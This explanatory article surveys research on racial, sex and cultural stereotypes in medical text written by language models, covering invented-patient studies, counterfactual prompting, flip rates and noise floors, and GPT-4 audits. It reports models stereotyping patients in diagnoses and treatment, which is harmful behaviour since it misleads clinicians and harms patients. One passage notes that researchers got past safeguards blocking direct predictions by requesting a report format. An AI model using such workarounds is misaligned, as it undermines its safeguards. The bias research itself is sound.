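# Demographic and cultural stereotypes in medical text written by language models

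## Stereotypes in medical text and how changing one detail reveals them

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers set those probabilities by training the model on enormous amounts of human writing. The model usually picks tokens partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers, which matters a lot when testing the model for bias.

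*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* lists several medical uses of language models, including decision support, triage (deciding how urgently a patient must be seen), patient education, mental health assistance and clinical notes. Teachers also use them to invent patients for students to practise on. Models learn from human writing, which includes beliefs about race, sex, religion and nationality, and those beliefs can appear in a model's text even when the case gives no reason for them. A model may make every patient with a certain lung disease Black, or rate a woman's chest pain as less urgent than a man's when their test results are identical.

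Stereotype leakage occurs when an association with a social group enters a model's output although nothing in the case supports it. Medical researchers usually call this bias. The term "stereotype leakage" originally had a narrower meaning in research on multilingual models, where it refers to stereotypes from one language community shaping what a model writes in another language. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) still uses it that way, crediting Cao and colleagues. "Cross-language leakage" is a clearer name for the narrower meaning.

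### Where the stereotypes could come from

One likely source of these stereotypes is medical practice. Doctors in the United States undertreat pain in minority patients relative to White patients. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, summarise evidence of this for post-operative, cancer and chronic pain, and in emergency departments. In one emergency-room study of patients with broken limbs, 57% of the Black patients received painkillers, compared with 74% of the White patients, though the two groups reported similar pain.

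*Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) gives that comparison as background to its study of what the people treating patients believed. In the study, 222 White medical students and residents read two mock cases, one about a Black patient and one about a White patient, rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended treatment. They then judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people, 11 of which were false. About half marked at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true.

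That count includes anyone who answered "possibly" to even one false statement, and the average trainee endorsed only about 12% of the false statements. But around 40% of first- and second-year students, and a quarter of the residents, accepted the false claim that Black people have thicker skin. Trainees who endorsed more of the false statements rated the Black patient's pain lower than the White patient's and made less accurate treatment recommendations, while those who endorsed few rated the Black patient's pain higher. These correlations can't show that the beliefs cause the undertreatment. The results do show that people with medical training hold these beliefs, and people with medical training write a lot of the text that models learn from.

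*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in psychiatry. African Americans with mood symptoms disproportionately receive schizophrenia-spectrum diagnoses, while White patients with similar profiles more often receive mood disorder diagnoses.

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) ran the first well-known check on whether language models had picked up such beliefs. They asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each, about some of the false beliefs from the Hoffman study and about obsolete race-based formulas. Two physicians read every answer. Each model repeated debunked race-based medicine in at least one of its 45 answers, often in only some of the five runs of a question.

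All four models gave false information about skin thickness but correctly answered that brain size does not differ by race. GPT-4 was right about pain thresholds every time, while some of Claude's answers described a biological difference. The models made errors about lung capacity only when the question mentioned a Black patient. Answers about kidney function mentioned race even when the question didn't. This is probably because the standard formula for estimating how well the kidneys filter blood used to raise the result for Black patients. Medical societies have since dropped the adjustment.

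None of those four systems is current. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the kidney error more exactly, on somewhat newer models, in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. They asked three models to estimate kidney function for 20,000 invented patients, then fitted each model's answers to an equation of the same form as the official one. The fitted equation shows the multiplier that each model in effect applied to Black patients. For GPT-4 it was 1.153, very near the 1.159 in the abandoned 2009 formula. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 1.227, higher than in the old formula. For Gemini 1.5 Pro it was 1.008, which is almost no adjustment.

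A model can also endorse a false belief without acting on it. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, gave two models Hoffman's statements and the mock cases. GPT-4 endorsed 9% of the false statements and Gemini Pro 24%, compared with 12% for the human trainees, but pain ratings did not differ significantly by race overall. For both humans and models, however, the Black patient was less likely to get a high pain rating where endorsement of the false statements was higher.

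### True differences, exaggerations and inventions

Four of the 15 statements in Hoffman's questionnaire are true, including that White people are less likely than Black people to have a stroke. A model that repeats this is stating an epidemiological fact, so a test should not count it as a stereotype.

Exaggeration is harder to spot because it starts from a real difference. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with HIV. If 40% of US patients with HIV are Black and 60% of the HIV patients in a model's invented cases are Black, the model has overstated a real difference by 20 percentage points. The belief about skin thickness, by contrast, has no real difference behind it. The kidney multiplier is now put in the same category, but official guidance included it for years, and a model trained on old textbooks would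 have learned it as fact.

Even a true difference between groups has limited use once a doctor knows something about the patient. Suppose the odds of a disease are 1 to 50 in one group and 1 to 100 in another. A test result that is 1,000 times as likely in sick people as in healthy ones raises those odds to 20 to 1 and 10 to 1, or probabilities of about 95% and 91%. A sensible doctor would treat the two patients alike. A model that still relies on the patient's group at that point is stereotyping, even if the statistic behind it is correct.

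Sex is the most difficult case, because some differences in care between women and men are clinically warranted. In the systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) point out that most studies varied gender identity, not biological sex, so it is unclear whether they captured the warranted differences.

### Letting the model invent the patient

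Researchers look for stereotypes in two main ways. In the first, they repeatedly ask the model to invent a patient with a named disease. They then calculate the share of invented patients who are Black, White, female and so on, and subtract the published share among real patients. Docking and colleagues, following a study of GPT-4 by Zack and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*, generated 36,000 cases this way, using 18 conditions, ten wordings of the request and two models, with 100 runs of each combination. They treated a gap of more than 20 percentage points as significant misrepresentation.

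This design separates exaggeration from true prevalence well because the calculation includes the true figure. Its weakness is that it requests one case at a time. If 60% of people with a disease are women, the typical patient is a woman, so a model that gets 100 separate requests for one case and writes about a woman every time has made a defensible choice each time. The resulting collection is still badly skewed and would mislead a student who learned from it. But the skew may come from a tendency to write the textbook case, as Docking and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't show how the model would treat an actual man with the disease.

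### Changing one detail

The second design, counterfactual prompting, addresses that question directly. A researcher gives the model a vignette (a short description of a patient), changes only one detail about the patient, gives the model the new version and compares the answers. The detail may be a label, such as "a Black woman", or an indirect cue to a group, such as a name or a custom. The right answer must stay the same for the comparison to mean much, so careful researchers have a clinician confirm that the new detail is medically irrelevant.

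The usual summary is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes. Write $a_i$ for the model's answer to case $i$ in its original form and $b_i$ for its answer after the change. Over $N$ cases,

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[b_i\neq a_i],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. When each case has a known correct answer $y_i$, as an exam question does, one can also ask how often the change spoiled a right answer. That is the harmful flip rate:

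$$\text{harmful flip rate}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i=y_i]\,\mathbf{1}[b_i\neq y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i=y_i]}.$$

Say a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. After the change, it gets 8 of those 80 wrong, gets 4 of the other 20 right, and switches from one wrong option to another on 2 more. The flip rate is 14%, and the harmful flip rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Accuracy falls by only 4 points, from 80% to 76%, so accuracy alone can make a model look steadier than it is.

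Adding a detail also makes the text longer, which can change answers by itself. Researchers can control for this by adding a neutral, irrelevant sentence in place of the cultural or demographic one. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri (2026), in *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, used a sentence about the patient arriving with a relative and showing identification. When one of their models, Llama-3.1-8B, had to give only the letter of the answer, it scored 64.7% on the original exam questions, 60.7% with the neutral sentence, and an average of 60.0% with a label for the patient's cultural group. Accuracy with the label was therefore 4.7 points lower than on the original questions, but only 0.7 points lower than with the neutral sentence.

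A single pair of versions can mislead in a subtler way, and the clearest example comes from outside medicine. Some researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, such as "Boys are good at math" and "Girls are good at math", instead of examining its answers. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) adds a second pair with the opposite claim, "bad at math". In its example, a Llama model gave both "good at math" and "bad at math" a higher probability after "Girls" than after "Boys". Depending on the model and language, 17% to 30% of the stereotypes tested produced contradictions of this kind. A researcher who looked at only one of the two pairs would have reported a bias, possibly in the wrong direction.

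### When a changed answer is only noise

McCalla and colleagues reason that if the two members of a pair get different diagnoses, the demographic change caused the difference, though the design can't show why. That conclusion is too strong for a single pair, because the model might have changed its answer even without the demographic change.

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model whether each of 100 patients, all men, needs urgent care. She runs the same 100 prompts again unchanged, and 9 answers change, which gives a noise floor of 9%. Then she changes "man" to "woman" throughout, and 12 answers differ from the first run. She would be wrong to report that the patient's sex altered 12% of the decisions, because most of those changes could be noise. With only 100 cases, the gap between 9 and 12 could easily be due to chance too.

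A floor of 9% is realistic for how often a model's decisions differ when nothing in the case changes. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent, a model that works through a case in steps from triage to prescribing to the final notes, ten times on each of 16 invented cases. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons between identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. All of the differences came from 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, and the other 75 came out the same in all ten runs.

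Across six models, the noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. It did not track model size, as the two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of the range. These figures come from only sixteen cases, and an earlier pass with four cases gave 13.6% for the first agent, so each audit has to measure its own floor rather than reuse these exact figures. An auditor cannot always remove the noise. Setting the temperature (the control for randomness in picking tokens) to zero removed it in three of four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own machine, but a model on a commercial server still gave different decisions in 2.3% of comparisons.

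The flip rate counts the 12 changed answers but ignores which way they changed, and a bias against women would show in the direction. If 6 went from "not urgent" to "urgent" and 6 went the other way, the model calls as many women urgent as men, and there is no sign of an overall tilt. If 11 went from "urgent" to "not urgent" and only 1 went the other way, the model calls ten fewer women than men urgent out of 100, but the flip rate is still 12%.

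If the changes are pure noise, each changed answer is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses split 11 to 1 or 12 to 0, in either direction, in 26 of 4,096 sequences, or about 0.6% of the time. This is an exact McNemar test, which needs only one run of each version.

So the flip rate can sit close to the noise floor while the average shift is real. Bellibatlu and colleagues give the algebra. Let $p$ be the probability that the model calls a given case urgent when the patient is a man, and $q$ the probability when the patient is a woman. A plain rerun changes the answer with probability $2p(1-p)$ for the man's version and $2q(1-q)$ for the woman's. Swapping the sex changes it with probability

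$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)=\frac{2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)}{2}+(q-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the noise floor, averaged over the two versions. The effect of sex appears only as a square, so a shift of 0.1 in the probability adds 0.01 to the flip rate, or one extra changed answer in 100.

This happens with another invented model. When the patients are men, it never labels the first 50 cases urgent and labels the other 50 urgent 90% of the time. When they are women, it labels the first 50 urgent 10% of the time and the other 50 always. Rerunning either version changes 9% of the answers on average, and swapping the sex changes 10%. Hardly anyone would notice the one-point difference. Yet the model labels 55% of the women urgent and 45% of the men, and whenever the swap changes an answer, the woman's case is the one labelled urgent.

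The problem gets worse if the auditor measures the noise on only one version. If a model calls a case urgent 60% of the time for a man and always for a woman, rerunning the man's version changes the answer 48% of the time, and swapping the sex changes it 40% of the time. The swap appears to have no effect, although the model treats the two patients very differently. Young and Matthews are right that nobody can attribute a flip rate below the noise floor to the patient detail, but such a rate isn't evidence of fairness either.

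Counting the direction of changes can also miss bias. A 6–6 split could come from a model that underrates women with chest pain and overrates women with abdominal pain, so that the two errors cancel. Distinguishing this from noise requires running each case repeatedly in both versions, which few studies do.

### How often studies find bias

Most studies that evaluate medical language models don't look for bias. *Bias Evaluation in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* (Gupta, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found 278 studies that did and 757 otherwise eligible ones that did not.

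The systematic review by Omar and colleagues covers 24 studies that looked for bias, published from 2021 to 2024. It counts 22 that found bias, including 15 of the 16 that examined gender and 10 of the 11 that examined race or ethnicity. The review's own table is more mixed than those totals. It lists no discernible gender bias in how GPT-4 recognised emotions, no significant racial bias in healthcare text from GPT-3.5 or in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy, and minimal bias in Spanish translations of questions about kidney transplants. Two of these studies are among the 11 on race or ethnicity, which is hard to reconcile with a count of 10 out of 11. Several of the 24 also have little to do with patients, such as one on recommendation letters and one on student advising. Omar and colleagues warn that the totals may be too high because journals publish negative results less often.

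## How GPT-4 stereotyped patients in invented cases, diagnoses and treatment

Many later studies of bias in medical language models copy their methods from one study of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and has since replaced several times. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) had the model invent patients for teaching, diagnose patients, recommend tests and treatment, and judge what patients were like. The paper came out online in December 2023, and the journal published a corrected version in June 2024.

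The first task used the invented-patient design, and the other three used counterfactual prompting. The researchers ran every prompt many times so they could compare whole sets of answers instead of single pairs, which removes much of the rerun noise that weakens simpler studies.

### Inventing patients

Zack and colleagues chose 18 conditions. Some are about equally common across groups, such as COVID-19. Others have known biological links to sex or ancestry, such as multiple sclerosis and sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease that usually affects the lungs). A few have real or perceived links to geography or poverty, such as tuberculosis and hepatitis B. For each condition, the researchers used ten prompts to request different kinds of case, from a full report to a one-line summary, all including the patient's demographic details. They ran each prompt 100 times and compared the resulting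 1,000 GPT-4 patients per condition with published US figures.

Of 1,000 sarcoidosis cases, 966 described a Black patient, 835 a woman, and 810 a Black woman. Women and people of African ancestry have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, so GPT-4 exaggerated a real difference. Still, a student who learned from these cases would almost never see the disease in anyone outside these groups. Rheumatoid arthritis and multiple sclerosis are more common in women, and GPT-4 made the patient a woman in 97% and 96% of the cases that stated a sex. For conditions that affect both sexes about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, most of its patients were men. It generally under-represented Hispanic and Asian patients, except in hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where it over-represented them.

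Some of this exaggeration could come from the way the model picks tokens. Zack and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, the default in the Microsoft service through which they ran GPT-4, and a temperature below 1 favours whichever option is already likelier. If the odds of one word over another are $o$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ they become

$$o_T=o^{1/T}.$$

A 60% preference at temperature 1 rises only to about 64% at temperature 0.7. If GPT-4 settled the sarcoidosis patient's race with a single word, reaching 97% at 0.7 would require a preference of about 91% at temperature 1, so most of the skew was already in the model's probabilities. Consistent with this, Zack and colleagues found no substantial difference when they tried temperatures from 0 to 1.

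### Naming a country, or asking for no bias

The researchers then repeated the task with an opening line in which the user claimed to be a medical educator in the United States, Canada or Norway. GPT-4 invented much the same patients for the United States as it had when no country was named. For Canada and Norway, it invented many more White patients for most diseases, although sarcoidosis patients were still disproportionately Black and hepatitis B patients disproportionately Asian.

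Zack and colleagues present the Canadian result as a mistake, because Canada "has a more racially diverse population than the USA". It's doubtful that the result is a mistake.

The paper they cite for it presents an economists' index of ethnic fractionalisation, which takes account of language as well as race, so Canada scores higher for having both English and French speakers. In the latest censuses, roughly 70% of Canadians were White, compared with about 58% of Americans (counting only non-Hispanic White people). A Canadian prompt should therefore produce more White patients, though GPT-4 may have produced too many.

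Researchers tried two further instructions to correct the skew. Asking GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group barely changed the patients. Asking it to avoid bias led it to over-represent women and Black patients in every disease, regardless of the real figures. The instruction to avoid bias contained no information about who gets the disease, so it gave GPT-4 no proportions to match. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from another study, in which self-prompting changed the ethnic mix of the patients but did not make it match disease statistics.

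### Swapping race and sex in teaching cases

To test diagnosis, Zack and colleagues used 19 cases from NEJM Healer, a teaching tool owned by the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case comes with a summary of one or two sentences and an expert's ranked list of possible diagnoses. They picked cases in which the patient's race and sex should not affect that list, so they left out lower abdominal pain, for example. They wrote eight versions of each summary, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, and asked GPT-4 for the ten most likely diagnoses 25 times per version.

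In seven of the 19 cases, GPT-4 ranked the expert's top diagnosis significantly differently between groups. Race or ethnicity made a difference in six cases and sex in four. The seven included migraine, heart failure and a flare-up of chronic lung disease. Zack and colleagues acknowledge that no group consistently got worse answers across the cases. They point out that an average could therefore hide differences that matter for individual patients.

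They also report that in 11 of 18 cases, the chance that GPT-4's top three diagnoses included the right disease varied by at least 0.1 between groups. This is much weaker evidence, because if a model listed the right disease in its top three half the time for every group, 25 runs of each of eight versions of a case would nearly always produce a gap that wide by luck.

One of the two cases the researchers examined in more detail described a sexually active teenager with a sore throat, whose correct diagnosis was infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever). GPT-4 ranked mononucleosis first for all White men and women, but it did so in 42 of 50 answers for Black men, 32 of 50 for Hispanic men and 32 of 50 for Asian men. In the other answers for these men, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. It also ranked acute HIV infection and syphilis higher for Black, Hispanic and Asian men than for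 White men.

Gonorrhoea is reasonable to consider in any sexually active teenager with a sore throat, and GPT-4 ranked it second on average across all the groups. Zack and colleagues accept that some of these associations may reflect real differences in how common the infections are. That could explain part of the result for Black men, since US surveillance finds higher rates of gonorrhoea among Black people than White people. But it can't explain why GPT-4 put gonorrhoea first in 18 of 50 answers for Asian men and in none for White men, because Asian Americans have lower reported rates than White Americans.

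The other case involved a patient who was short of breath because of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. GPT-4 ranked panic and anxiety disorder higher for women (7.5 on average) than for men (8.6), which fits a well-known error in which doctors attribute women's heart and lung symptoms to anxiety. But the clot's average rank was 1.0, so GPT-4 made the right diagnosis for nearly every patient, and the stereotype only affected the position of a diagnosis near the bottom of the list.

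Zack and colleagues mention as another limitation that short teaching summaries differ a lot from hospital records. Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, used real notes from 50 heart and blood-vessel patients. They swapped the patient's sex in each note and asked GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, for ten diagnoses, repeating the request 100 times for each version. They then compared the lists with the patient's actual diagnosis at discharge.

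The swap made no significant difference in 39 of the 50 notes. GPT-4o did worse for the woman in eight and worse for the man in three. The largest gap was for an abdominal aortic aneurysm (a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery), which had an average rank of 9.1 for the woman and 6.2 for the man. Most of the other gaps were under one place.

The paper's title overstates these results. If each of the 11 differences were equally likely to favour either sex, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would happen about 23% of the time. One of the eight, for coronary artery disease, is also doubtful as printed. The average ranks were 3.06 and 3.03, but the reported confidence interval for the difference, 0.86 to 0.89, doesn't contain the estimate of 0.04.

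The results for anxiety are more consistent. Krieger and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked anxiety or panic higher for the woman in four of the same 11 notes and higher for the man in none. In the note about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, its average rank was 6.5 for the woman and 8.1 for the man. This matches the result for the lung-clot case, but again the correct diagnosis was at or near the top for both sexes.

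### Scans and heart tests

GPT-4 also recommended next steps for the 19 teaching cases. Each case's symptoms stayed the same whatever the patient's race or ethnicity. GPT-4 suggested advanced imaging, such as a CT or MRI scan, in 34% of its answers for Black patients and 43% for White patients, a statistically significant difference. It also referred Black and Hispanic patients to specialists slightly less often than White patients, but those gaps could be due to chance. The study doesn't establish how many of the patients needed a scan, so the higher rate may have been too high or the lower one too low.

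Zack and colleagues used a vignette from an earlier study of bias among cardiologists. They asked GPT-4 to rate the importance of two heart tests from 1 to 10, repeating the request 200 times for each sex. One was a stress test, which records how the heart responds to exertion. The other was angiography, a more invasive test that uses dye and X-rays to look for blocked arteries.

GPT-4 rated the stress test 8 or higher in 58% of answers for the woman and 71% for the man. It always gave angiography a middling score, averaging 5.0 for the woman and 5.3 for the man. The cardiologists in the original study also favored the man, but on angiography, which they were more likely to see as highly useful for him. They rated the stress test about equally for both sexes. These results come from one vignette, and a different heart patient might have given a different result.

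### Which patients GPT-4 suspected of exaggerating

For the last task, Zack and colleagues adapted eight vignettes from a study of unconscious bias among nurses. Each describes a difficult situation and comes with three questions or statements, such as that the patient is exaggerating their pain. The original vignettes varied the patient's job, which the researchers replaced with race and sex. GPT-4 rated its agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers ran every combination 25 times and collected 4,800 answers. GPT-4's ratings differed significantly between groups on five of the 22 statements that used the scale.

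One of those results runs against the usual stereotype, because GPT-4 gave White men the highest score for suspected exaggeration, 3.84. Asian men scored 3.44, Hispanic men and Asian women 3.12, Black men 2.76, Hispanic women 2.72 and Black women 2.24, the lowest of these groups. The Hoffman study found that medical trainees who held false beliefs about race rated a Black patient's pain lower than a White patient's, so a model that had absorbed the same beliefs should give Black patients high suspicion scores.

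A possible reason is that developers train models not to make offensive remarks about minorities, which could leave White men as the only group it is safe to doubt. The study didn't test this. It also didn't find the pattern everywhere, since two vignettes included the statement about exaggerated pain and the paper singles out only one. The scores measure suspicion rather than treatment decisions, so later audits of pain treatment are better evidence about who would get painkillers.

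Other statements produced more familiar stereotypes. GPT-4 rated its agreement that the patient was abusing Percocet, an opioid painkiller, at 2.80 for Black men, compared with 2.20 for Asian, Black and Hispanic women and 2.36 for White women. These scores are all below the neutral point of 3, so on average the model disagreed with the statement. The significant gaps the paper reports are all between Black men and groups of women, which makes it hard to separate race from sex. GPT-4 was also more inclined to agree that the family was hiding a history of alcohol abuse when the patient was a Hispanic woman (3.13) than an Asian woman (2.36).

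### Repeating the experiment with reasoning models

Zack and colleagues tested only GPT-4 but suspected that other models had similar biases. Docking and colleagues repeated the invented-patient experiment with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Both are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The table compares the errors in their 36,000 cases with GPT-4's, all measured against US figures.

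| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions with an error above 20 points for at least one race | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with an error above 20 points for sex | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Median over-representation of Black patients | 15 points | 44 points | 31 points |

Errors on sex were about as common as before, but errors on race were somewhat more common, and Black patients were over-represented by a much larger margin. DeepSeek-R1 also overstated the Asian share of patients with one condition by 47 percentage points and the Hispanic share of patients with another by 53.

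The GPT-4 column uses the data that Zack and colleagues published rather than a new run alongside the other two models. Docking and colleagues also changed the prompts to specify a US population. They argue that this should have brought the newer models closer to US figures, which would favor those models in the comparison. In the GPT-4 study, mentioning the United States made little difference, so the change of prompt probably doesn't explain the larger errors. Both reasoning models date from January 2025, more than a year before the paper appeared in May 2026.

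Docking and colleagues also read DeepSeek-R1's working for 20 randomly chosen cases. The model chose the patient's group by noting that the disease was "more prevalent in" it, without giving any figures. This is only a small sample, but it suggests how a true statement can lead to a badly skewed set of patients. Suppose a group makes up 13% of a population and has three times everyone else's risk of a disease. Its share of the patients is

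$$\frac{0.13\times 3}{0.13\times 3+0.87\times 1}\approx 0.31.$$

The disease is more prevalent in that group, but 69% of patients belong to other groups, so a model that always picks the group with the highest risk will be wrong more often than right. Describing the patient as a woman can be defended as writing the typical case when most people with a disease are women, but that defence fails when the group at highest risk is a minority of the patients.

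Krieger and colleagues also asked for 1,000 invented patients with each of 15 heart and blood-vessel conditions. GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of the 15, by an average of 30 percentage points. Men made up 90% of its heart failure patients, when the true share is about half. GPT-4o did better but still over-represented men in 11 conditions, by an average of 19 percentage points, and over-represented women in the other four.

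Results also depend on which diseases a researcher picks. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* reports that three chatbots did not over-represent Black or Hispanic patients in any of the cancers it covers. It notes that in the earlier study, GPT-4's figures for Black patients with colon cancer were also close to the real ones. But it found that ChatGPT and Gemini linked substance abuse to Black and Hispanic patients more often than to White or Asian patients.

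Few people who use models to write teaching cases check them for stereotypes. Zouakia and colleagues reviewed 72 studies of such materials, 40 of which used a model from the GPT-4 family. They cite only four that explicitly evaluated bias, including the one by Zack and colleagues.

### Whether US figures are the right comparison

Zack and colleagues judged GPT-4's over-representation of groups relative to patients in the United States. Their main prompts named no country, so the model arguably had no reason to match US figures. This does little to explain the results for sarcoidosis, because GPT-4 produced much the same patients when the prompt did name the United States, and the reasoning models made large errors with a US population specified.

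The objection is stronger for hepatitis B and tuberculosis, because most people with these diseases live in Asia and Africa. Asian patients with hepatitis B are over-represented by US standards but typical worldwide, so a teacher in Manila would have no reason to object to such a case. The US comparison is also wrong for the Canadian and Norwegian prompts, and the study has no disease figures for either country.

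The US figures are also less reliable than the phrase "true prevalence" suggests. The paper cites a study of deaths for endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, and a study of one health care system's members for rheumatoid arthritis. These may be the best sources available, but the people who die of a disease can differ from the people who have it. Flaws in the comparison data could explain an error of 5 or 10 points, but much less easily one of 40.

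In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, to invent patients with hypertension, diabetes or hepatitis B. They excluded patients who lived outside China and compared the rest with Chinese national surveys. Even though the models and surveys came from the same country, the errors were large. Ernie made 79% of its hypertension patients men, compared with 42% in the survey. Qwen gave 20% of its hypertension patients a minority ethnicity, about twice the real share, while Baichuan never wrote about a minority patient. Only 22% of Chinese hepatitis B patients are highly educated, but the share was 92% in Qwen's cases and 85% in Baichuan's. Because Qwen included too many minority patients and Baichuan included none, no other choice of national figures could have made all three models accurate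 on ethnicity.

Liu and colleagues also reran the 19 teaching cases on three Chinese models, varying sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance. The rank of the top diagnosis changed significantly in 11 cases, compared with seven for GPT-4. This doesn't mean the Chinese models are more biased, because the researchers varied more characteristics and pooled the three models' answers. They had 1,200 answers for each sex, while Zack and colleagues had 100, and a larger sample can detect smaller differences.

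If the prompt names no disease, the natural comparison is with the whole population. *Demographic biases in AI generated simulated patient cohorts* compares the age, sex and ethnicity of 250 UK patients generated by each of two GPT models with those of the UK population. It infers sex and ethnicity from the patients' names, which adds some error.

A teacher may not want cases to match the population. If 90% of patients with a disease are female, an accurate set of ten cases would include one man, but the teacher might prefer three so that students learn to recognise the disease in men. Zack and colleagues measured how much the patients in GPT-4's cases differed from US patients, not how useful the cases were for teaching. But a set of sarcoidosis cases in which 97% of patients are Black represents US patients poorly and is also poor for teaching. A teacher can avoid the problem by picking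 each patient's race and sex first, with a table and a random number, and asking the model to write only the rest of the case.

### Simulated patients that answer questions

Even when the patient's group is fixed in advance, the model still generates everything else about them. Medical schools have begun using models as simulated patients for students to interview. *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) describes an audit of this use, which researchers posted as a preprint in September 2026. The scenario was an interview to decide whether a patient should take PrEP, a drug that prevents HIV infection. The researchers ran 4,320 conversations with fixed questions, covering 216 combinations of six demographic factors.

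Yesil reports that anal sex appeared in every gay man's case, 83% of bisexual men's and 3% of heterosexual men's. Some difference is realistic, but a student who practised on these patients could learn to infer a man's risk from his orientation without asking about his sexual practices. Together, the six demographic factors explained 32% of the variation in the patients' overall sexual risk, so the patients weren't pure stereotypes.

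The audit looked for stereotypes both in the script the model writes for each patient and in the answers it then improvises in conversation. Its scripts gave women higher alcohol use, but in conversation it played them as drinking less. These biases cancelled out, so a check of only the finished conversations would have found no difference in drinking between the sexes. The evidence covers one scenario, and a simulated patient with chest pain or depression might bring out other stereotypes.

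## Reports, summaries and replies written for different patients

Researchers could compare GPT-4's invented patients and ranked diagnoses by counting them. Reports and letters are harder to compare because a model will word most sentences differently even when it writes two letters from the same prompt. To find out whether the patient's group affected the text, researchers have to turn the prose into something they can count or grade.

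| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment score | How positive or negative the wording is | Stereotypes in neutral wording, such as an invented trip abroad |
| Reading level | Length of sentences and words | What the text tells the patient |
| Word counts | How often certain words appear | Negation ("denies using cocaine") and any word not on the list |
| Expert grading | Whether clinicians consider the text biased | Clinicians often disagree, and they can see which group each text is about |
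| Automatic flags | Whether a second model detects a stereotype | The second model can overlook stereotypes or see ones that aren't there |

### Reports with an invented history

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, took 200 patients from published case reports. They removed any mention of race or ethnicity, then described each patient as Asian, Black, Hispanic or White in turn. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received only what was known before treatment and had to complete a report in nine sections, including the patient's history, the treatment, the cost without insurance and the days in hospital. Yang and colleagues chose this format because the models' safeguards often blocked direct requests for a prediction, but the models would usually make one as part of a report.

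Three members of the team read the reports for the different groups side by side. In 16 of the 200 cases, they judged that GPT-3.5 had described the patient's background in a biased way. For example, it wrote that Black men had been on a safari trip in South Africa. In 21 cases, the diagnoses differed markedly between groups. From identical information, GPT-3.5 could diagnose HIV in a Black patient, tuberculosis in an Asian patient and a cyst in a White patient. In 11 cases, the White patient got clearly better treatment, such as surgery for cancer when the Black patient got conservative care.

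These counts have no baseline for random variation. Yang and colleagues used a high temperature, so GPT-3.5 would also have written different reports about the same White patient on different runs, and they don't report how often those differed as much as the reports they compared. Each reader also judged a different third of the reports, so no second reader checked the judgements. Chance is unlikely to explain the safari, but it could explain a cyst in one report and tuberculosis in another.

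The team also compared the projected costs and hospital stays. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 gave the White patient the higher figure.

| White patient compared with | Higher cost for the White patient | Longer stay for the White patient |
|---|---|---|
| Black patient | 59% | 58.5% |
| Hispanic patient | 57% | 57.5% |
| Asian patient | 60.5% | 63.5% |

These percentages show only how often one patient's figure was higher than the other's, so the typical gap could be 50 dollars or 50,000. The evidence is also weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues tested each split as if it came from 4,000 separate answers, but every percentage is a multiple of half a point, which suggests one comparison for each of the 200 patients. With 200 comparisons, a split at least as uneven as 57 to 43 would happen by chance about 6% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 59 to 41 about 1% of the time.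 The 63.5% for stays compared with Asian patients would be very unlikely by chance.

GPT-3.5's ranking of the groups matches real health spending per person in the United States, which is highest for White people, followed by Black, Hispanic and Asian people. A model that predicts a higher bill for a White patient may therefore be correct. But a hospital that used such predictions to plan care would repeat the inequality in spending.

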